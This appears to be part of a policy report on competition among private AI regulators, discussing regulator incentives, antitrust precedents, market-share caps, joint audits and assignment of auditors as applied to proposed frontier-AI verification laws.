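With the default values in Bova and colleagues, two safe companies earn about 49 units each. Without a good regulator, a company that cuts corners while its rival stays safe earns about 60, so both are tempted to cut corners, but if both do, they earn only about 30 each. With a good regulator, a company that cuts corners against a safe rival earns about 44, less than the 49 it would earn by staying safe. The regulator's investment can therefore change how the companies behave.

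Good tools cost the regulator 1 unit, so it needs a reason to buy them. The government can offer 1.2 units in two ways. A "bounty" pays the regulator for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" incentive pays it by default, but the government takes the money back if it finds the regulator missed unsafe companies. The table shows what the regulator earns.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
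|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails when companies adjust to how well the regulator can detect violations. If the regulator buys good tools, companies become safe and it has nobody to catch, but if it doesn't, companies cut corners and it can't catch them. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because a regulator that deterred every company from cutting corners would still earn nothing from it.

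The vigilant incentive pays the regulator for preventing unsafe behaviour. When companies are safe only under a good regulator, the regulator earns 0.2 if it invests and nothing if it doesn't. But if companies became safe regardless of what the regulator did, it would earn 1.2 by getting rid of its tools.

Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied the peers who earned the most. Under the bounty, regulators gave up on good tools and companies behaved as if there were no regulators. Under the vigilant incentive, many regulators invested in good tools and companies were much safer. Some regulators still became complacent after a period of good behaviour, and unsafe companies then returned.

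The paper also compares this market with a government agency that has equally good tools and always uses them. The agency prevents more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down in cases where society would prefer speed. Private regulators avoid some of that delay because they stop investing when it isn't profitable, which is an advantage if the danger is small or uncertain. If a disaster would do great harm to people outside the company, Bova and colleagues find that slowing companies too much becomes a minor concern, so a regulator's readiness to stop investing would be much less desirable.

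The vigilant incentive also relies on the government to discover what regulators miss. Suppose it discovers only a fraction q of these failures. A regulator without tools then keeps its payment, g, with probability 1 − q, while one with good tools keeps the whole payment but spends 1 unit. Investing is worthwhile if:

**g − 1 > g(1 − q), or g > 1/q**

The government has to pay just over 1 unit if it always discovers failures, and more than 10 units if it discovers one in ten. A larger payment can make up for weak checking to some extent, but no payment is large enough if officials never discover failures.

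The model assigns each company to a regulator, so no regulator can win clients by being lenient. For the question of standards, this is the model's largest omission. Bova and colleagues do expect companies to pay more to a regulator that they think will judge them favourably, and warn that companies' rewards could outweigh the government's. With the numbers above, a company gains up to 11 units if its regulator has no tools, many times the government's payment of 1.2. The model also leaves out collusion and assumes 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than frontier AI is likely to have.

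### What regulators have to do to win business

Rival regulators become lenient when leniency wins clients and nobody is likely to notice, as with New York's garages and with Gujarat's auditors under the old rules. They become strict when a reputation for strictness is valuable, as it was for S&P's insurance clients, or when someone checks their work and penalizes them for mistakes. The table applies this to the FRONTIER Act.

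| Condition | Encourages leniency | Encourages strictness | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The developer, if it mainly wants approval | Officials, or customers who value a hard test | The developer, from a list of licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The developer, which can refuse to renew | A common fund, with a bonus for accuracy | The IVO provisions don't name a payer |
| Who checks | Nobody | A separate team that repeats some of the work | The Under Secretary, who receives each report and can order a special assessment |
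| Whether outcomes are visible | Harm is rare or appears years later | Harm is frequent and officials can trace it to one regulator | Catastrophes are rare, so officials have to judge the precautions |

Letting a car company choose and pay its own regulator may do little harm if officials can count accidents and trace them to the right regulator, because a regulator that let standards slip would soon lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark's argument is convincing for harms that can be counted and traced this way, and competition could bring cheaper and faster oversight with little risk.

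For harms that officials can't see, selection and checking matter much more. The FRONTIER Act gives the government a good deal of information about IVOs' work, but the IVOs produce most of it themselves. The Act's special assessments would be more useful if officials ordered some at random instead of waiting for a reason to suspect a problem. Paying IVOs from a common fund would help only partly if developers still chose their IVOs, because an IVO that lost a client would still lose the income attached to that client.

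If someone other than the developer assigned the work, regulators could still compete for more of it by finding real flaws quickly and cheaply. Officials would have to reward accuracy rather than simply pay per flaw, since a regulator could then exaggerate harmless ones. Bova and colleagues raise the same objection to bounties. Developers could still report on cost and delays, which would give regulators a reason to work quickly.

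If the government lets developers choose their regulators and can't check the results, adding more regulators will probably make oversight of catastrophic risks weaker.

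## What antitrust law and market-share rules can do

Competition among regulators is worth protecting where officials can check the results, and most governments already have laws to protect it. Hadfield and Clark expect antitrust law, which deals with cartels and monopolies, to help stop one regulator from taking over the market. They say a government might also have to limit each regulator's market share.

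### What antitrust law reaches

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. Suppose three AI regulators secretly agreed to add $5 million a year to every developer's fee. In the United States, each developer could sue for three times its loss, or $15 million for every year the agreement lasted. But if the regulators reached the same high fee by watching one another, without any agreement, they generally wouldn't be breaking the law.

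Authorities can also block mergers. If three regulators had two clients each and two of them merged, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would rise from 3,333 to 5,556. The American merger guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800. The authorities might not hear about the deal in time, though, because companies generally have to report only deals worth more than about $130 million. The merging regulators could also argue that one of them was about to close anyway. American law allows that defence in some cases, and the claim would often be true in a market where losing one client can put a regulator out of business.

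Antitrust law bars a dominant regulator from using its position to shut out rivals, for example by forbidding a biology laboratory to work for anyone else. But it doesn't ban dominance itself. American law lets a firm that won its customers with a better service keep them and charge monopoly prices. EU law can treat very high prices as an abuse, though authorities seldom bring such cases.

Antitrust law therefore can't help when five developers can support only one regulator, or when one regulator is better than the rest. It also can't shorten the months a new regulator needs to learn how a developer's systems work.

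Antitrust enforcement is also slow. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article about the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and AI models, points out that enforcement comes after the harm and proceeds case by case, which can take years. The article argues for rules that shape a market in advance instead. Its argument applies at least as well to private AI regulators, because a market with three of them could permanently lose one while a court was still hearing the case.

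One remedy the article recommends is cooperatives, which are businesses owned by their users. This model would suit private regulators badly because their users are the developers they oversee. A cooperative would put those developers in charge of their own regulator.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

Private regulators might claim that antitrust law doesn't apply to them because they are doing the government's work. Dentists in North Carolina tried a similar argument.

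By 2003, non-dentists in the state were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering its members' competitors and their suppliers to stop, and many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider evicting the non-dentists. These competitors left the market, although state law didn't say that whitening teeth counted as dentistry.

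The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American antitrust authorities, took action against North Carolina's dental board, which replied that it was a state agency and so immune. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). When people who compete in a market also regulate it, they are immune only if the state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises what they do. A state official who doesn't compete in that market must actually review the substance of each anticompetitive decision and be able to veto or change it. The same test applies to private bodies.

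Under California's SB 813, a state agency decides who becomes an IVO, so existing IVOs have no vote on whether to let in a rival. If the agency handed that decision to a committee of IVOs, the committee would closely resemble the dental board. It would be open to an antitrust claim unless an official reviewed each refusal and could overturn it.

The ruling also helps regulators that want to agree on strict tests. A state could pass a law allowing IVOs to set a common minimum test, and have an official approve or amend each version. The IVOs would then have a good claim to immunity for the test. They would still have no such claim for an agreement on fees, even if the official was present when they made it and did not object.

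### When federal regulation replaces antitrust law

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal scheme, so different precedents would apply. In the leading case, which arose from the technology boom of the late 1990s, sixty investors accused ten investment banks of agreeing to impose extra charges on anyone who wanted shares in popular new companies. Some buyers allegedly had to promise to buy more of the shares later at higher prices.

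In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out investors' antitrust case against banks, even though it assumed for the sake of argument that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already disapproved of the banks' practices. The line between legal and illegal cooperation among banks was fine and complicated, and the Court feared that juries would misjudge it and deter banks from useful cooperation. Investors also had less need of antitrust law because they could sue under securities law.

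The Court considered four things, which would probably lead to different answers for an agreement among IVOs on fees and one on tests:

| What the Court considered | IVOs agree on fees | IVOs agree on a common test |
|---|---|---|
| Does an official have power over this conduct? | Doubtful, as the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power over fees | Yes, the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments and approves each IVO's methods |
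| Does the official use that power? | Probably not | It depends on how active the Under Secretary is |
| Would antitrust law conflict with the official's rules? | No | Possibly, if the official encouraged a test that a court might treat as a cartel |
| Is the conduct central to what the scheme regulates? | No | Yes |

Fee-fixing would probably remain illegal, while a test the Under Secretary had approved might be safe from antitrust claims, which is roughly what the public would want. Close government regulation alone wouldn't exempt IVOs from antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service's *“Clear Incompatibility” Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* explains that regulation provides immunity only if it clashes with antitrust law or is so pervasive that antitrust claims would disrupt it. The bill's protection from lawsuits wouldn't help IVOs either, since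 it covers losses from catastrophes, not excessive fees.

Antitrust law might no longer cover fees if Congress later let the Under Secretary approve them, perhaps to restrain a monopoly. In an earlier case that the U.S. Supreme Court relied on, stockbrokers who had fixed their commissions escaped antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise those commissions, even though it was about to ban many of the fixed rates. The FRONTIER Act has no sentence stating that antitrust law still applies, but Congress could prevent such an exemption by adding one, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

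Non-profit regulators would also have to obey antitrust law. The boiler safety device case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), involved a non-profit society with more than 90,000 members. Its codes were only advisory, but many federal, state and local rules incorporated them. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, and the Court held that its non-profit status was no excuse. A committee of AI evaluators that published a voluntary test could have similar influence if officials copied the test into licensing rules. The committee could then be liable if a member used its letterhead to discredit a rival's method, even if the other members knew nothing about it.

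### When a government sets a minimum fee

EU law gives governments more freedom to limit price competition among private regulators than it gives the regulators themselves. Italy required building firms that wanted public contracts to be certified by a private company called an SOA. SOAs competed for clients, but the state set a minimum fee. One of them, SOA Nazionale Costruttori, challenged the minimum.

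The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case (C-327/12) in December 2013. It treated the SOAs as ordinary businesses under competition law, since they made their own profits and losses and any company that met the conditions could become one. The court found that the state's minimum fee didn't break the competition rules. The fee restricted companies' freedom to set up in Italy, but Italy could justify it as a way to make certifiers less dependent on their clients and protect the quality of their work. The Italian court had to decide whether the fee went further than necessary.

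An EU country could probably defend a minimum fee for AI regulators in the same way, but regulators that agreed on a minimum among themselves would be running a cartel.

A minimum fee would stop regulators from winning clients with low prices and then testing less to save money. It could also help a small regulator survive. In the invented market with six equal developers, if the fee raised the margin on each client from $10 million to $15 million, a regulator would break even with two clients instead of three.

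However, a regulator that earns more from each client has more to lose by upsetting one. A minimum fee would also stop a newcomer from offering a discount, which may be the only way to persuade a developer to bear the cost of switching.

### Capping market share

A market-share cap applies even to a regulator that won its clients fairly, so it can prevent dominance that antitrust law allows. But it can also leave every regulator with too few clients.

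In the market with six equal developers, a 40 per cent cap would limit each regulator to two clients, since 40 per cent of six is 2.4. The cap would prevent a monopoly, but three regulators with two clients each would all lose $10 million a year.

A 50 per cent cap would let two regulators break even with three clients each, but both would then be full. A developer unhappy with one regulator could move to the other only if another developer agreed to swap places. The developers could no longer threaten to leave, and that threat was the reason for having two regulators.

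The conflict eases as the number of developers grows. The table shows what a 40 per cent cap would do if a regulator still needed three clients:

| Developers | Most clients one regulator may serve | Fewest regulators that could serve everyone | Clients those regulators need to break even | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 9 | All three lose money |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 | At least one loses money |
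| 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | All three break even, but nobody can switch |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 | All three can break even, with two places free |

The FRONTIER Act would probably cover five to eight developers. With these invented costs, a 40 per cent cap would fail for any number in that range.

Higher fees could make the cap workable. Six developers could support three regulators if each developer paid an extra $5 million a year, or $30 million in total, and the cap would limit how many could avoid paying by joining the largest regulator. The cap should be 50 per cent rather than 40, so that a regulator with two clients could take on a third. If one regulator closed, the other two could then take over its clients without breaking the rule.

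The government would also have to decide how to measure market share. If it capped each regulator's share of fees at 40 per cent and one developer paid 45 per cent of all fees in the market, no regulator could legally be that developer's sole regulator. If it counted clients instead, one regulator could sign the three biggest developers and leave rival regulators with the small ones.

A regulator that has reached its market-share cap can choose which clients to keep. It might drop the most troublesome developer, which could easily be the most dangerous one, and leave it to a weaker regulator. It would also have less reason to improve its methods, since better methods couldn't win it more clients. And a cap makes collusion easier to sustain, because a regulator that undercut the others couldn't take the whole market.

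American banking law has a softer market-share cap. Since 1994, it has generally barred a bank from buying a bank in another state if the two together would hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. A bank can still pass 10 per cent by attracting customers. JPMorgan Chase, already over the limit, could buy First Republic in 2023 because the law makes an exception for failing banks.

A similar rule would suit AI regulators better than a hard cap. It would stop a leading regulator from buying its rivals but let it win clients with better work. The exception for failing firms would probably matter more than in banking. If one of three AI regulators were about to close, the largest might be the only one able to buy it, and the government would then have to approve a merger of the kind the rule was meant to prevent.

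### Giving smaller regulators a chance

The EU tried a gentler approach with credit rating agencies. Since 2013, a company that plans to hire two or more agencies has had to consider at least one with no more than 10 per cent of the market. If it doesn't hire an agency that small, it must record that decision. The EU's financial markets authority publishes a list of agencies and their market shares to help companies find small ones.

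The rule was very easy for companies to follow and seems to have changed little. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still have about nine-tenths of the EU market. A company can comply by considering a small agency, deciding that investors want a well-known one, and recording that decision.

The 10 per cent threshold wouldn't work for AI. With six equal developers, a regulator with one client would have almost 17 per cent of the market, so only a regulator with no clients would qualify. The rule would instead have to favour any regulator with, say, fewer than two clients. Even then, a regulator may be small because its tests are poor, and officials shouldn't push a frontier developer towards it for the sake of competition.

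The government could instead give smaller regulators some of its own work, such as the special assessments that the Under Secretary could order under the FRONTIER Act. The bill doesn't reserve these for the IVO that did the original assessment. If officials gave them to an IVO with few clients, the smaller IVO would gain experience with a frontier developer's systems, and the larger IVO would know that a rival might check its work.

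### Two regulators for each developer

France has long required companies that publish group accounts to appoint two auditors, who share the work and both sign the audit report. Smaller firms can gain experience beside a Big Four firm, and a company that drops one auditor still has another that knows its business. Denmark had a similar rule but ended it in 2005.

After the construction company Carillion collapsed, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered capping the Big Four's share of large audits. In April 2019 it instead recommended joint audits for most of the FTSE 350, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. The government preferred a weaker version called managed shared audit, in which a smaller firm would audit some of a company's subsidiaries and a Big Four firm would usually stay in charge. It planned to keep a market-share cap in reserve. Ministers promised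 legislation in 2022, and a new government promised a draft bill in 2024, but none of these measures had become law by early 2026.

In the invented AI market, suppose each of the six developers hired a lead regulator and a second one. Sharing the work wouldn't by itself pay for another regulator, because the same $60 million of margin would still cover only two. If each developer paid $5 million more, the money could be divided like this:

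| Regulator | Role | Margin per client | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leads for three developers | $10 million | $30 million |
| B | Leads for the other three | $10 million | $30 million |
| C | Second regulator for all six | $5 million | $30 million |

All three regulators would break even. Regulator C would lose only a sixth of its income if a developer dropped it, so it could risk being blunt. If a developer's relationship with Regulator A broke down, C could take over as lead without spending months learning the developer's systems.

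This costs developers the same extra $30 million a year as supporting three separate regulators, but it has other risks. Each regulator might miss a danger because it assumed the other had checked for it. The two would also work together every week, which would give them many chances to agree on fees. And two teams would have access to each developer's secrets instead of one.

### Letting the government assign the work

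A government could choose each developer's regulator itself, by lottery or on merit. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient regulator, and no regulator could end up with most of the clients unless officials allowed it. Random assignment was part of the Gujarat experiment that made pollution auditors more honest.

The US Senate voted for something similar in May 2010. Its amendment to the Dodd-Frank financial reforms would have set up a board to pick the agency that gave the first rating to each complex security, such as a bundle of mortgages. The final law weakened this to a study, and left the SEC free to choose another solution. The SEC published the study in 2012 and never created the board.

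England already assigns auditors to local councils. A company called Public Sector Audit Appointments takes bids for contracts from audit firms and decides which firm audits which council. Councils can opt out, but nearly all take part. The contracts that began with the 2018–19 accounts cut standard fees by 23 per cent. Auditors finished only 9 per cent of the 2020–21 audits on time, and the backlog grew to hundreds of audits.

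The pandemic, a shortage of staff and complicated new accounting rules contributed to the delays. But a review for the government had warned in 2020 that fees were too low to pay for proper work. Assignment removed the auditors' reason to please each council, but it also created one powerful buyer that could save money by paying too little. If a government assigned AI regulators to developers and pushed fees below the regulators' costs, the regulators would leave, and developers would have nobody to assess them.

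Assigning developers to regulators by lottery can leave regulators with less reason to improve, since it rewards good and bad work equally. Officials could instead give better regulators better odds. Suppose two of six developers needed a new regulator each year. Officials could assign one to the regulator whose findings had held up best in repeat tests, and the other by a lottery among all three regulators. A good regulator would then grow, but it couldn't be sure of getting both developers.

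With so few regulators, the lottery might leave officials little choice. If one of the three were too busy and another had a conflict of interest, the third would be picked every time. Developers might also fairly object to a regulator that lacked the skills to assess their systems. Letting a developer reject one regulator, with a written reason, would deal with most such cases, but if there were only two regulators, the developer would in effect be choosing its own.

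### Keeping the owners apart

Two regulators that look like rivals may have the same investor. Suppose a fund owns 30 per cent of each. If one takes a client worth $10 million a year from the other, the fund gains $3 million from one stake and loses $3 million from the other. It has no reason to want them to compete, and its representatives may tell both boards this.

The EU limits common ownership of credit rating agencies. An investor with 5 per cent or more of one agency generally can't own 5 per cent or more of another. The rule exempts diversified funds, such as pension funds, that don't influence how the agencies run their business. American law restricts people from sitting on the boards of two competing companies.

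A ban on common ownership has fairly few drawbacks, but it would shrink the already small group of investors who understand AI evaluation. It would also miss many of today's evaluators, because they are non-profits and have no owners. Two non-profits that depend on the same foundation might avoid competing for clients, as two companies with the same investor might. A better rule would cover any person or organisation that supplied a large part of a regulator's money.

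The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report where their money comes from and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill doesn't require them to be independent of one another.

### A public regulator of last resort

If only one private regulator survived, or none had room for another client, a public body could take over the clients left without a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would need something like this if its only licensed IVO closed.

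Britain's energy market shows how this might work. In 2021 rising gas prices put more than two dozen household suppliers out of business. The energy regulator, Ofgem, moved most of their customers to other suppliers. But Bulb had more than 1.5 million customers, too many to move that way, so administrators kept it running with government money until Octopus Energy took it over at the end of 2022. A government could similarly let other AI regulators take over a small rival's clients but run a large one itself until it found a buyer. That would make the threat to revoke a dominant regulator's licence more believable.

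A public regulator could also hold down a monopolist's fees. If the monopolist charged $20 million for work that the public regulator offered for $12 million, developers could switch. But if the public regulator charged below cost, it would drive private regulators out and become a monopoly itself. Its fee should therefore be somewhat higher than the competitive price.

It would need staff in place before an emergency, which would cost about $30 million a year in the invented market. Experienced people might not want to sit idle until then, so they could spend ordinary years repeating a sample of the private regulators' tests, which would also keep their skills fresh.

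The developers that came to the public regulator might be those that private regulators had refused. Something similar happened with insurance for English law firms. Firms that no insurer wanted could join a special pool, which became so expensive for the insurers funding it that the solicitors' regulator closed it in 2013. For frontier AI, though, the public might be safer if government experts examined a developer that every private regulator had refused.

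The public regulator shouldn't be part of the office that licenses its private rivals. If it were, an official could win a client by revoking an IVO's licence, and would have the same kind of conflict of interest as the North Carolina dentists.

### What the AI laws contain

None of the main American measures limits how much of the market one regulator may serve. Connecticut instead caps the number of verifiers at five. Even if all five had equal shares, the concentration index would be 2,000, above the American threshold. If one closed, the others could take its clients immediately, but a new firm would need state approval before replacing it.

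California's rules keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. According to Mondaq, each IVO will also have to send the state a yearly report on its methods, changes in how it is run, and any funding that could affect its independence. Officials could use those reports to spot two IVOs with the same backer. But the rules Mondaq describes wouldn't stop one IVO from auditing every developer in the state, as long as it had no improper ties to any of them.

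The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, comes closest to dealing with concentration because it would require a yearly report on the IVO market. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would write the report and recommend ways to protect IVOs' independence from the AI industry. The bill doesn't ask for recommendations on competition, or specifically for figures on market shares, fees or how often developers switch IVOs.

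The first report would be due a year after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days of that year to write the licensing rules, so the report might describe a market with one or two IVOs and hardly any clients. Congress would still have time to postpone the deadline for hiring an IVO if only one had qualified.

Later reports would be more useful if they triggered a response. For example, Congress could let the Under Secretary stop an IVO from taking new clients if two reports in a row showed that it served more than half the market and that at least one rival had room for more clients. These conditions would avoid imposing a cap on a market too small for one. The Under Secretary might try to create such a rule under the bill's general power to run the licensing scheme, but an IVO could argue in court that Congress had never mentioned market share.

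The rules described so far address different failures, and some of them make another failure worse:

| What goes wrong | Rule that could help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few developers to support several regulators | Minimum fees | Developers pay more, and newcomers can't offer discounts |
| | Public regulator of last resort | Taxpayers fund experts who may have few clients, and low public fees could drive out private rivals |
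| One regulator dominates | Merger control | Little, but it can't touch a lead that a regulator won fairly |
| | Market-share cap | Regulators may fall below break-even scale, drop difficult clients or find it easier to collude |
| | Preference for smaller regulators | Little if it is voluntary, but developers can ignore it, and a compulsory one could favour weak regulators |
| Switching costs too much | Handover of records and portability | Easier switching may also help developers escape a strict regulator |
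| | A second regulator for each developer | Higher fees, more people with access to secrets, and more contact between rivals |
| Regulators collude | Antitrust fines and lawsuits | Cases take years, and high fees without an agreement are usually legal |
| | Ban on common ownership | Fewer investors and donors can fund new regulators |
| Regulators win clients by being lenient | Assignment by the government | Developers can't leave a slow regulator, and the government may pay too little |
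| | Repeat tests by a separate team | The government has to hire scarce experts of its own |
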